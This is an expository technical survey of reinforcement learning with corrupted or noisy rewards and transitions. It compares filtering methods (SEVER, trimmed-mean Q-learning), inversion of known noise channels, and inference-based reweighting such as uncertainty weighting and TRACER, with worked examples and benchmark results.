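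Earlier methods for corrupted rewards and transitions could not handle a fixed share of bad episodes. A 2019 method by Lykouris, Simchowitz and others had a regret bound that grew as C√T in tabular problems, where C is the number of corrupted episodes and T is the total number. The bound is useless once C reaches √T. With a million episodes, that happens at 1,000 corrupted episodes, or 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues first prove a limit on what any method can do. For every algorithm there is a problem in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy within

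ε / (2(1 − γ))

of the best one, even with unlimited data. A one-step example shows where this comes from. Action A succeeds 50% of the time. Action B succeeds 50.5% of the time in one world and 49.5% in another. In the first world, an attacker with an ε of 1% can turn enough of B's successes into failures to make its success rate look like 49.5%. The learner then sees the same data in both worlds. Whichever action it settles on, it loses half a percentage point in one of them, which is ε/2. Over a long horizon the loss can recur at every step, hence the division by 1 − γ.

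They protect the *natural policy gradient*, a method that improves a policy in rounds. In each round the learner runs a batch of episodes, each yielding one state-action pair and an estimate of its Q-value. The learner fits a linear formula that predicts these estimates from features of the pair, then makes actions with high predictions more likely.

This method turns out to be fairly robust without any filter, provided the false rewards stay between 0 and 1. A share ε of such rewards raises the mean squared error of the linear formula by an amount of order ε. The loss in the policy's value depends on the square root of that error, so the final policy is within order

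W √( |A| κ ε / (1 − γ)³ )

of the best one. |A| is the number of actions, W limits the size of the formula's weights, and κ measures how poorly the starting states cover the ones that the best policy visits.

If false rewards can be of any size, a single episode can ruin the linear fit. Filtered Policy Gradient therefore replaces ordinary regression with a filter called SEVER, which Diakonikolas and colleagues had published in 2019:

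1. Fit the formula to all the remaining samples.
2. For each sample, compute the gradient of its squared error, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the weights.
3. Subtract the average pull, then find the direction in which the pulls vary most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its pull along that direction.
5. Stop if the average score is below a threshold based on the expected noise. Otherwise draw a random number between zero and the highest score, delete every sample that scores at least that much, and return to the first step.

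A small group of false samples can shift the fit a long way only if they pull hard in the same direction, which makes the variance in that direction unusually large. False samples that survive the filter pull too weakly to do much harm. In each pass, the filter deletes a sample with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, so it also deletes some genuine samples.

As long as ε stays below a fixed constant, SEVER keeps the mean squared error to order √ε, even when the corrupted rewards are unbounded. Taking the square root of that error gives a policy within order ε^(1/4) of the best. At a corruption rate of 1%, ε^(1/4) is 0.32 and √ε is 0.1, and reducing the rate sixteenfold only halves ε^(1/4). The larger figure applies to an attacker who can corrupt rewards by any amount, against whom the ordinary method has no guarantee, so it doesn't show that filtering does harm.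 Neither method's guarantee requires the learner to know ε in advance. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better method could close the gap between ε^(1/4) and the lower limit of order ε.

The guarantees require that Q-values be linear in the features and that the starting states already cover the important parts of the problem. For a version that explores on its own, the bound weakens to order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. With ten features and 1% corruption (ε = 0.01), this expression is about 52, before any constants.

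Zhang and colleagues added the filter to TRPO, a neural-network relative of the natural policy gradient, and trained it on six simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmarks. The attacker corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of their rewards and multiplying them by a factor m. For each algorithm, the researchers used the value of m, from 1 to 64, that did the most damage. Plain TRPO learned well on clean data but failed completely under attack, and a factor of 64 harmed it most in every task. With or without an attack, TRPO with the filter performed as well as plain TRPO did on clean data.

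When m was 100, plain TRPO taught a simulated half-cheetah to run backwards, while the filtered version still taught it to run forwards. The plain TRPO result fits the average observed reward, which is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 times the true average if the corrupted episodes are otherwise typical. Moving forwards then looks slightly worse than moving backwards.

On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid robot, plain TRPO withstood factors of 1, 2 and 4, as the theory for bounded rewards would suggest. The filter caught a growing share of the false data as m increased, so false rewards were easiest to find when they were most dangerous. This is the best argument for filtering, but the design of the attack made that result more likely. The attacker could vary only the attack's size and did not try to keep the false samples just below the filter's threshold. Each result also rests on only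 three training runs.

The filter is also hard to scale to large networks. To find the direction of greatest variation, it needs a table with one row per sample and one column per parameter. For 10,000 samples and a network with a million parameters, the table has 10 billion entries.

### Robust Q-learning

Plain Q-learning updates its value table with every observed reward, unfiltered. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that under Huber contamination it still converges, but to the values that would be correct if the corrupted average rewards were the true ones. These can be arbitrarily far from the true values. Suppose that going left truly gives a reward of 1 and going right gives −1. An attacker who reports −199 for left and +199 for right in 1% of rounds changes left's average to 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 and right's to +1, so the learner converges on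 going right, the wrong choice.

Their remedy is to replace the latest reward in the update with a trimmed mean of every reward seen so far for the same state and action. Since a trimmed mean can still go badly wrong on an unlucky sample, the learner also caps it at a threshold proportional to r̄, the largest size a genuine reward can have. The rest of the update is unchanged. The method is *synchronous*, meaning that a simulator supplies a fresh reward and next state for every state-action pair in every round. The attacker can falsify all the rewards in up to a share ε of the rounds so far, but not the next states, and the learner has to know ε. After T rounds, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, the largest error in the table is of order

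r̄ / ((1 − γ)^(5/2) √T) + r̄ √ε / (1 − γ)

plus a starting error that fades faster. The first term is what Q-learning achieves on clean data. The second remains however long training lasts. The paper's abstract describes it as proportional to ε, but the theorem proves only √ε. According to Maity and Mitra, the approach also extends to genuine rewards with no upper limit, provided their variance is finite.

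Most agents have no such simulator and visit one state-action pair at a time. Maity and Mitra's 2026 *asynchronous* method handles this case. After each step, the learner adds the new reward to the history for that pair, computes the trimmed mean and uses it to update only that pair's entry in the table. If the trimmed mean exceeds a threshold, the learner uses zero instead. It also uses zero for every reward during an initial period, until it has probably visited each pair often enough for the trimmed mean to be reliable.

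The method assumes Huber contamination of the rewards, correct next states, and a way of acting that keeps returning to every state-action pair. The learner must know ε, or an upper limit on it, and λ, the share of steps it spends on the pair it visits least. A variant does not need to know the size of the rewards in advance, because its threshold grows over time without limit. When the data come from one continuous run, the learner uses only widely spaced steps, because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

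The error that remains after unlimited training is of order

s √ε / (λ(1 − γ))

where s is the larger of the greatest mean reward and the greatest standard deviation. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can guarantee better than order σ√ε/(1 − γ), with σ the greatest standard deviation. These two results differ by a factor of 1/λ, which can be large. Their main test problem had 25 states and 10 actions, or 250 pairs, so λ was at most 1/250 and the guarantee was at least 250 times weaker than the lower limit, leaving constants aside.

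*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) removed this factor and allowed the attacker to falsify next states as well. The learner divides training into long batches and keeps the Q-table fixed during each one. For every state-action pair, it collects the observed rewards and the *look-ahead values*, the highest Q-values available in the observed next states. At the end of the batch, it takes a trimmed mean of the rewards and limits the result to a plausible range. It clips the look-ahead values to a known range from −B to B and averages them. It then updates every entry at once, with a step size α.

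If Δ is the largest error in these averages, the largest error e in the table changes from one batch to the next according to

new e ≤ (1 − α(1 − γ)) × old e + αΔ

After many repetitions, this settles at Δ/(1 − γ) or less. Every pair gets an update after every batch, so λ no longer multiplies the damage from corruption, although rarely visited pairs still slow ordinary learning.

False next states do damage through the look-ahead values. A false value inside the known range is wrong by at most 2B, so a share ε_s of them shifts the average by at most 2Bε_s. The error is proportional to ε_s rather than to its square root, because the learner knows the range in advance and doesn't have to estimate cut-offs from the data. The overall error that remains is the larger of

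s ε_s / (1 − γ)² and σ √ε_r / (1 − γ)

where ε_r is the corruption rate for rewards. With 1% corruption of each kind, s = σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both expressions equal 1. With γ = 0.99 they are 100 and 10. True Q-values in that problem can't exceed 100, so the guarantee against false next states says nothing useful about a learner that looks that far ahead.

The improvement also depends on corruption occurring at random steps. If a learner spends 0.4% of its steps on some pair, an attacker who can choose which steps to corrupt needs less than half of a 1% budget to falsify every reward for that pair. No average of those rewards would then help.

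The batches must also be very long. For 250 equally visited state-action pairs, a γ of 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 180 million steps. The simulations were much shorter. They used a grid world with 100 states and 40 actions, which gives 4,000 pairs, and some runs had batches of only 1,000 steps, enough to visit at most a quarter of them.

Even so, the methods did well in simulation. When an attacker shifted 0.1% to 1% of the rewards by −10,000, the asynchronous method stayed close to the correct values, while plain Q-learning made large errors. The batching method gave similar results with false rewards of −1,000,000 and random next states. Both papers also include runs with 10% to 30% corruption, which their theory does not cover because the published formula trims at least 12ε from each end, which would be 120% of the data when ε is 10%.

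One of these tests shows how misleading observed rewards can be. In a game called CliffWalking, the agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and the best route takes 13 steps. The attacker sometimes replaced the penalty for a fall with a reward of up to 100,000. An agent that keeps falling can then collect high rewards in training, so Maity and Mitra judged the learned policies on a clean copy of the game.

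### Rare events that are real

A trimmed mean treats a very high or very low reward the same way whether it is genuine or false. Maity and Mitra acknowledge this difficulty by allowing genuine rewards to be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but do occur.

A learner can't always tell from rewards alone whether an extreme value is genuine or corrupted. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 in 1% of tries and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 0.1. If the action's true reward were always 0 but an attacker reported 10 in 1% of tries, the records would look the same. More generally, genuine rewards with standard deviation σ can include a value of about σ/√ε that occurs with probability ε and adds ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean. A learner that can't tell whether such values are real can't know the mean more precisely than that, which is why √ε appears in the lower limit as well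 as in the guarantees.

The mistake can be dangerous when the rare event is a disaster. For example, a robot might gain 1 whenever it skips a safety check, except that one time in 200 it breaks down and loses 1,000. The true mean is about −4. A trimmed mean set for 1% corruption cuts off at least 8% of the rewards at each end, so it comes out at +1, and the robot learns to skip the check even if nobody has tampered with its data. The guarantee still holds, because the standard deviation is about 71, which makes σ√ε about 7, and the error is only about 5.

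The problem is less serious when extreme values occur on both sides. Maity and Mitra tested Q-learning with heavy-tailed noise and no corruption. Plain Q-learning became much less accurate, while the robust version remained stable. The noise distribution was symmetric, so trimming removed about as much from each end and mainly reduced the variance.

A designer can also keep trimming from removing a disaster by representing it as a state instead of an unusual reward. Robust Q-learning compares each reward only with other rewards for the same state and action, so if the reward in the robot's "broken" state is always −1,000, trimming won't remove it. The rare transition into that state still affects the learned Q-values, because the 2024 method and the asynchronous one don't trim next states, and the batching method clips look-ahead values only at limits well beyond any true Q-value.

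This doesn't help with Filtered Policy Gradient, whose samples are total rewards over a run of steps, because a genuine disaster anywhere in the run can make the total an outlier. But deletion, unlike a trimmed mean, at least produces a list of suspect episodes, so a developer can review them and restore any whose rewards were genuine.

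## The case for inverting a known noise process

A learner cannot filter out a faulty sensor's false successes, like those for action B, because they look just like real ones. But if the rate of each kind of sensor error is known, the learner can calculate what the average reward would have been without the errors.

Inverting a known noise channel gives an unbiased estimate, so the error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, even if the sensor reports 40% of all failures as successes. Trimmed means, by contrast, are guaranteed accurate only to within an error of order √ε, however much data the learner collects.

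### From survey answers to bandits

The idea comes from survey research. People who have evaded tax may refuse to answer a question about it, or lie. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed protecting them with chance. The respondent gets two opposite statements, such as "I have evaded tax" and "I have never evaded tax". A spinner that only the respondent can see picks the first statement with probability p and the second otherwise, and the respondent answers "true" or "false" to whichever it picks. The interviewer can't tell what any one answer means. But if a share π of the population has evaded tax and everyone answers honestly, the share of "true" answers is

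λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and the interviewer can solve this for π:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 38% of respondents answer "true", the estimate is (0.38 − 0.3)/0.4 = 20%. This estimate is right on average, even though no individual answer is reliable. Warner's spinner is a noise channel with error rates ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.3 and a signal factor J of 0.4.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) applied similar reasoning to classification, in which a program learns to sort examples into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. The paper assumed that some training labels had flipped at random, at a rate that depends on the true class. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. For any loss, the paper constructed an altered version whose average over the random flips equals the loss on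 the true label. The altered loss subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label, then enlarges the result to make up for the weakened signal.

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, brought known noise to bandits. In their model, each action a has a known function g_a that turns its true mean reward into its mean observed reward, and the functions may differ between actions. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the noise channel formula, g_a(mean) = ρ0 + J × mean, and the learner can run it backwards. For the two actions with faulty sensors, it gets

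A: (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.6

B: (0.65 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.5

A is ahead again, although B still has the higher observed success rate.

While the learner is exploring, it has only rough estimates, so it needs to invert a range instead of a single number. For each action, an algorithm by Gajane and colleagues called kl-UCB-CF finds the range of observed success rates compatible with the data so far and converts it into a range of true rates. It then takes the action whose range reaches highest, so it tries both actions that have done well and actions it has little data on. Their other algorithm, a form of Thompson sampling, draws a plausible observed rate at random for each action, converts each draw to a true rate and takes the action with the highest result.

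Gajane and colleagues also prove how much regret is unavoidable. This depends on how hard it is to distinguish B's observed rate from the rate B would show if it were as good as A, not on the gap between the observed rates of A and B. If B's true rate were 60%, like A's, its sensor would report 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% successes, so the learner must tell 65% from 70%. In a long run of T rounds, any learner that performs well on all problems of this kind has to try B about 173 × log T times, compared with 49 × log T if both sensors were perfect. For rewards of 0 and 1, both algorithms achieve the lowest possible regret, apart from terms that grow more slowly.

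This method can work even when the sensor is usually wrong. If the sensor reports the opposite of the truth 90% of the time, J is −0.8, and the sensor is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. Inversion fails when J is zero. When the function from true mean to observed mean is nonlinear, inversion can also fail because two different true means produce the same observed mean.

Designers rarely know a sensor's error rates exactly, but they do in the main application of Gajane and colleagues, where the noise is deliberate. A user's device randomises each response before sending it to a recommendation system, so not even the system's owner sees the true answer. *Local differential privacy* sets a limit k on how many times more probable any report can be under one true answer than under the other. The best scheme for yes-or-no answers sends the true answer with probability k/(k +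 1) and the opposite otherwise, which gives J = (k − 1)/(k + 1). With k = 3, the device sends the true answer 75% of the time and J is 0.5.

*Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (Gajane, 2023) extends kl-UCB-CF to users whose tastes change abruptly at unknown times. The new version uses only feedback from recent rounds. The noise can also change over time, provided the learner always knows the current error rates.

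### Correcting each reward

A bandit learner can correct its averages, but Q-learning and policy-gradient methods use a reward at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each observed reward with a *corrected reward* that equals the true reward on average. With rewards of 0 and 1, they need two values: c0 to use when the learner observes 0, and c1 to use when it observes 1. These must satisfy

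(1 − ρ0) × c0 + ρ0 × c1 = 0, when the true reward is 0

ρ1 × c0 + (1 − ρ1) × c1 = 1, when the true reward is 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives J × (c1 − c0) = 1, so the two corrected values lie 1/J apart. Putting this back into the first equation gives

c0 = −ρ0 / J and c1 = (1 − ρ0) / J

Both are cases of a single rule:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ0) / J

| Action | Observed 0 becomes | Observed 1 becomes | Average corrected reward |
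|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0.42 × (−0.125) + 0.58 × 1.125 = 0.6 |
| B | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.35 × (−0.8) + 0.65 × 1.2 = 0.5 |

None of the four corrected values is a possible true reward. For example, a reported failure of B counts as −0.8, although no try can earn less than 0. The negative value makes up for the failures that B's sensor reports as successes. The corrected rewards are right on average, but they vary more than the observed ones.

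The same method works for any finite list of reward values. Let R be the column of possible true rewards and R̂ the column of corrected rewards, one for each value the learner can observe. For every true value, the corrected rewards must average to that value under the probabilities in the matching row of the confusion matrix M. Written for all rows at once, this is

M R̂ = R, so R̂ = M⁻¹ R

The inverse M⁻¹ does not exist if, for example, two true values produce every reading with the same probabilities, and no amount of data could then tell them apart. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the reward range into intervals and treat each interval as one value. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but require a larger matrix.

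### When a shared channel changes the ranking

Some learners can safely skip the correction. In online advertising, a message reporting a click can get lost, but no message arrives without a click. If the network loses 20% of these messages, ρ0 is 0 and J is 0.8, so the correction counts every reported click as 1.25. The correction doesn't change which advertisement looks best, provided all of them lose the same share of clicks. More generally, if all actions in a bandit share the same binary channel, the channel only shifts and rescales their mean rewards, so their order stays the same as long as J is positive.

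With three or more reward values, a shared channel can reverse the order. Suppose rewards can be 0, 1 or 2, and the sensor always reads 0 and 1 correctly but reads a 2 as 0 in 60% of cases:

| True reward | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

An action that always pays 2 then has an average observed reward of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while one that always pays 1 averages 1. Without correction, the learner picks the worse action even though both have the same sensor. A binary channel can't do this because it maps only two true values, and two points always lie on a straight line. Here, true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have averages of 0, 1 and 0.8, which don't lie on a straight line. The correction replaces readings of 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 5. A reading of 2 becomes 5 because it appears in only 40% of the cases where the true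 reward is 2, and 0.4 × 5 = 2.

Even a binary channel can mislead a learner if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. The noise adds ρ0 to the average observed reward at every step, whatever the agent does. If all episodes have the same length, this adds the same total to every policy and doesn't change their ranking. But suppose an agent can either finish a task in 5 steps, with a true reward of 1 on the last step, or wander for 50 steps and earn nothing. With ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.1 and no discounting, the average observed total is 4 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.3 for finishing and 50 × 0.1 = 5 for wandering. The correction subtracts 0.1 from every observed reward and divides the result by 0.8, which restores the true totals of 1 and 0 on average.

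This effect can also help an agent by accident. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with completely perturbed rewards for comparison. A one-legged hopping robot still scored 1,089.7, compared with 1,844.2 on clean rewards. The false rewards were positive on average, and an episode ends when this robot falls, so it earned more reward by staying upright. A running robot whose episodes have a fixed length got no such benefit, and its score dropped from 1,948.5 to −365.6.

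### Q-learning with corrected rewards

Plain Q-learning can converge to the wrong values when rewards are corrupted, as Maity and Mitra showed. Wang and colleagues prove that with corrected rewards it converges to the true optimal Q-values, with probability 1. Their theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions and a known, invertible M. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must keep visiting every state-action pair, and the step sizes η_t must satisfy

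Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞

The first condition keeps the steps large enough for the learner to move away from any starting values, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both.

The proof adds little to the usual one for Q-learning. The reward enters the update only as an added term, so replacing it with a value that has the same average leaves the average update unchanged. The corrected rewards also have finite variance, because an invertible M gives only finite values. Learning takes longer, however, and Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/J² when rewards are binary.

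The theorem still holds if each state has its own confusion matrix, provided the learner uses the right one in each state. Separate matrices can describe many errors that a single shared matrix cannot, but the learner must know many more error rates. With three reward values, each matrix has six independent entries, so a problem with 1,000 states requires 6,000 error rates.

### The control and Atari experiments

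Wang and colleagues tested the correction on algorithms and games that were standard in 2020. In CartPole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. It earns a reward of 1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps. The researchers replaced a fixed share of these rewards with −1. The table shows average scores for Q-learning and for dueling DQN, a neural-network version of it, when the learner knew the confusion matrix.

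| Rewards replaced | Average observed reward per step | Q-learning, uncorrected | Q-learning, corrected | Dueling DQN, uncorrected | Dueling DQN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 170.0 | 165.8 | 187.8 | 181.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 134.9 | 149.3 | 168.6 | 198.7 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 11.8 | 195.2 |

Episode length explains much of this pattern. With 10% or 30% false rewards, each step still earns a positive reward on average, so the uncorrected learner still gains by keeping the pole up. At 10%, the correction even made the scores slightly worse. At 70%, the average reward is −0.4 per step, so the uncorrected learner loses less by letting the pole fall, which ends the episode.

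At the 70% noise level, Q-learning scored only 71.1 when Wang and colleagues averaged the rewards, which reduced the noise but didn't correct its bias. It scored 172.1 with corrected rewards and 182.3 with both. In these runs, the learner had to estimate the confusion matrix itself by taking a majority vote among the readings for each state and action. The good scores are puzzling because most of the readings are false at the 70% level, so a majority vote should pick the wrong value.

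The Pendulum task, in which the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there, has continuous rewards between about −16 and 0. Wang and colleagues divided this range into 17 intervals and let the noise move a reward from any interval to any other. At a noise level of 70%, an algorithm called NAF scored −7.35 without correction and −2.26 with it. At 10%, the scores were −4.48 and −0.89.

The Atari experiments used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Each figure below is the sum of its scores on five games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest.

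| Noise level | Uncorrected | Corrected, known matrix | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,242 | 17,448 | 70% |
| 30% | 5,577 | 12,258 | 120% |
| 70% | 1,494 | 12,806 | 757% |

The 757% figure reflects the uncorrected learner's poor performance more than the strength of the correction. If 70% of rewards flip symmetrically, scoring a point lowers the average observed reward, so uncorrected PPO learns to avoid scoring. It scored exactly zero on Seaquest. The totals also give most weight to Carnival and Phoenix, the games with the largest scores. At the 10% noise level, the score on Alien fell from 1,835.1 to 1,737.0 when the known matrix was used for correction. Wang and colleagues report no scores for training on true rewards in these five games, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance the correction recovered.

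In some of the CartPole runs, agents trained on corrected rewards learned faster than agents trained on true rewards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra randomness made the agents explore more. Most scores are based on only three training runs, so some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

### Using the most frequent reward

The *distributional reward critic* of Chen and colleagues doesn't need a confusion matrix. It relies on a different assumption, that for each state and action the most frequently observed reward value is the true one. They call noise of this kind *mode-preserving*. The method works as follows:

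1. Divide the range of possible rewards into intervals of equal width.
2. Train a neural network to predict, from the state and the action, how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval.
3. For each reward the agent receives, look up the interval that the network considers most likely.
4. Shift the reward from the interval in which it was observed to the most likely one.

Suppose the intervals are 1 wide and the noise has moved a true reward of 3.4 up by four intervals, to 7.4. If the network has learned that rewards for this state and action usually lie between 3 and 4, the method subtracts 4 and recovers 3.4. Chen and colleagues prove that this recovery is exact if the noise is mode-preserving and moves rewards by whole intervals, the designer knows those intervals, and the network is flexible enough and has unlimited data.

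The most frequent reading of a reward can be correct even when the average is misleading. Suppose a sensor reads a true reward of 2 as 0 in 40% of cases, and a true reward of 1 as 2 in 40% of cases. An action with a true reward of 2 then averages 1.2, while an action with a true reward of 1 averages 1.4, so the worse action looks better. The most frequent readings for the two actions are still their true rewards, 2 and 1.

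But if the sensor reads a 2 as 0 in 60% of cases, as in the earlier example, the most frequent reading is 0 and the critic would treat the better action as worthless. Inversion handles this case. Chen and colleagues list mode preservation as a requirement for inversion even when the matrix is known, but the formula M⁻¹R requires only that M be invertible, although estimating M by majority vote does require mode preservation.

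The critic also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same true reward. Actions A and B violate this because each sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The most frequent reading is 1 for both, so the critic would give both a reward of 1 and could not choose between them. Inversion uses averages, so it works even when true rewards are random.

Chen and colleagues also developed a version for designers who don't know the right intervals. It trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and compares their prediction errors. In theory, the lowest achievable error rises as the intervals get finer, then levels off once there are as many intervals as in the noise process. The method is designed to find the point where the error stops rising. It estimates the range of rewards from the 5th and 95th percentiles of those observed so far.

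The tests covered CartPole, Pendulum and four simulated robots, with ten training runs per setting. Under noise that moves rewards between intervals, the new methods were within 5% of the top result in 40 of 57 settings, compared with 16 for the best existing method. On the robots, the version given the intervals reached that mark in 35 of 48 settings, even though it was compared with Wang and colleagues' correction using the exact confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues attribute this to variance. Inversion uses only the observed reward, so its output for the same state and action varies. The critic's network makes a single prediction for each state and action, and also learns from similar ones.

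These tests favoured the critic, because noise that scatters rewards over many intervals usually leaves the true interval the most frequent. Under other kinds of noise, such as normally distributed errors, the critic's lead was small. The version with unknown intervals came first or close to first in 27 of 48 settings, compared with 24 for a 2018 method by Romoff and colleagues that predicts the average observed reward.

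The critic can also fail when nearly all true rewards lie in the same interval. On the running robot, the network appeared to predict that interval for every state and action, which would erase the rare rewards that show the agent how to improve. The version that estimated the number of intervals did better on this robot than the version that was given it, possibly because wrong estimates made the agent's early behaviour more varied.

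## The case for inferring which data are wrong

Filtering protects a learner when false data are rare, and inversion works when the designer knows the error rates. Many datasets meet neither condition. For example, a robot's log may contain errors in a third of its records, from causes that nobody wrote down.

The learner can still compare records with each other. A robot's position at one step limits where it can be at the next, and similar situations usually call for similar actions. A record that conflicts with many others is probably wrong, but it is hard to check one that resembles no others. The learner can therefore estimate how far to trust each record, then reduce the influence of doubtful ones or replace their contents. Unlike deleting records, this keeps whatever is still useful in the damaged ones.

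### Weighting samples by uncertainty

He et al. (2022) introduced *uncertainty weighting* for bandits whose rewards are linear in known features. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2023) extended it to nonlinear rewards and to problems with many steps. A later paper led by Ye adapted it to stored data.

In a one-step problem, each observed reward y_i is the true mean reward f(z_i) for a state-action pair z_i, plus random noise and an alteration c_i by the adversary. The sizes of the alterations add up to C. Ordinary regression looks for the function with the smallest total squared error. The weighted version divides each squared error by a number σ_i²:

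minimise Σ_i (f(z_i) − y_i)² / σ_i², with σ_i² = max(1, U_i / α)

U_i is the uncertainty of the sample, and α is a constant that the designer sets. A sample keeps its full weight if U_i is at most α and loses weight above that. For a linear function with features φ_i, the uncertainty is

U_i = √(φ_iᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_i), where Λ = Σ_j φ_j φ_jᵀ / σ_j²

The quantity 1/U_i² acts as the number of samples that point in the same direction as φ_i. If every action has its own feature and all samples have full weight, U_i is 0.01 for an action tried 10,000 times and 0.5 for an action tried four times.

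False rewards do the most damage where samples are scarce. Raising one reward by 1 shifts the average of 10,000 rewards by 0.0001, but the average of four by 0.25. This also holds when samples share features. Suppose the farm robot assumes that its reward is θ × dose, and its log holds 100 tries with a tenth of a dose and one with a full dose. In ordinary regression, raising the full-dose reward by 1 raises the estimate of θ by 0.5, while raising a small-dose reward by 1 raises it by only 0.05. With α = 0.1, the full-dose record keeps about a tenth of its weight, and the two shifts become roughly equal, at 0.095 and 0.090.

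U_i depends on the state and action but not on the reward, so uncertainty weighting gives the full-dose record less weight even if its reward is correct. It estimates where a false reward would do the most harm, but not which rewards are false.

This is enough to limit the total damage. In the linear case, altering one reward by c_i moves the fitted function by |c_i| × U_i/σ_i², on a scale set by Λ. The formula for σ_i² keeps U_i/σ_i² at or below α, so all the alterations together move the fit by at most αC. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the fit is then

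√(ln N) + αC

where ln N measures how many different functions the learner has to choose among. If α is √(ln N)/C, corruption adds no more to the error than ordinary noise does.

The learner pays for this protection in the directions where it has down-weighted samples, because it learns about them more slowly. For each such sample, U_i = U_i²/(ασ_i²). The sum of U_i²/σ_i² over all rounds is at most of order d, the number of features, so these uncertainties add up to at most d/α. Multiplying by the error √(ln N) gives a cost of dC. The total regret over T rounds is therefore of order

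√(T d ln N) + dC

For nonlinear functions, Ye and colleagues replace d with the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the largest number of inputs in a row whose outputs can each still be surprising after the earlier ones have been seen. The guarantee holds against an adaptive adversary, but the learner must know C to set α this way.

The regret due to corruption is now an additive term that doesn't grow with T. Earlier efficient methods for linear bandits had a regret of order √T + C√T, where C multiplies the ordinary regret. Like the C√T bound for tabular problems, this becomes useless once C reaches √T. With a million rounds and C = 1,000, the additive bound is only about 2,000, ignoring other factors.

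Weighting stored data is more complicated because every weight depends on all the others. Ye's offline algorithm starts with all σ_i² equal to 1, computes the uncertainties, updates the weights and repeats until no σ_i² more than doubles. For the farm robot's full-dose record, σ_i² goes from 1 to 7.1 and then to 9.4, where the algorithm stops. The exact solution is 9.5. In linear problems, corruption makes the resulting policy worse by an amount of order dC/n, where n is the number of episodes. This matches the known lower limit, provided the data cover what the best policy does and the learner knows C.

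The practical version, which later papers call UWMSG, estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks. The offline paper reports a 104% improvement over the previous best uncertainty-based method under corruption. Independent tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, were less favourable. They ran UWMSG on three simulated robots from D4RL, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. UWMSG averaged 52.8 when 30% of the rewards were random but only 3.1 when 30% of the next states had random errors, although its designers meant it to handle both. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards and next states, averaged 23.8.

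### Entropy as a sign of corruption

Bayesian inference can estimate how likely a record is to be false. Suppose 30% of a dataset is false, and a certain reading is ten times as likely in a false record as in a true one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a record with this reading is false is 0.3 × 10 / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7) = 81%. This is the *posterior* probability, which updates the initial 30% using the reading. But the calculation requires a model of what false records look like, which the designer usually lacks.

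TRACER, the method of Yang and colleagues, treats corruption as uncertainty about the total future reward instead. It learns a posterior distribution of this value for each record, in four steps that it repeats throughout training:

1. An ensemble of networks predicts the distribution of future reward for each recorded state, action and reward.
2. Further networks predict the state, action or reward from the value distribution and the other parts of the record. The training loss penalises poor predictions, as well as value distributions that change when a predicted element replaces the recorded one.
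3. TRACER measures the *entropy* of each value distribution, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out, and divides the loss from step 2 by the exponential of this entropy.
4. The policy copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values.

The second step uses *variational inference*, which approximates the posterior with a manageable distribution because the exact posterior is too hard to compute. The exponential in the third step makes the weights easy to interpret because, for a value spread evenly over a range, the exponential of the entropy is the width of the range. Before TRACER's normalisation, a record whose value is spread evenly over a range of width 10 would count one-fifth as much as a record with a range of width 2.

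The tests used the same three robots, with errors in 30% of the states, actions, rewards or next states. Some errors were random, and others came from an attacker who lowered the output of a trained value function or reversed the rewards. The main comparison was with RIQL, a 2024 method that combines an ensemble of value estimates with a loss that limits the effect of outliers.

| Corruption | Behaviour cloning | UWMSG | RIQL | TRACER |
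|---|---|---|---|---|
| One element, random | 23.7 | 27.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| One element, adversarial | 20.5 | 17.5 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
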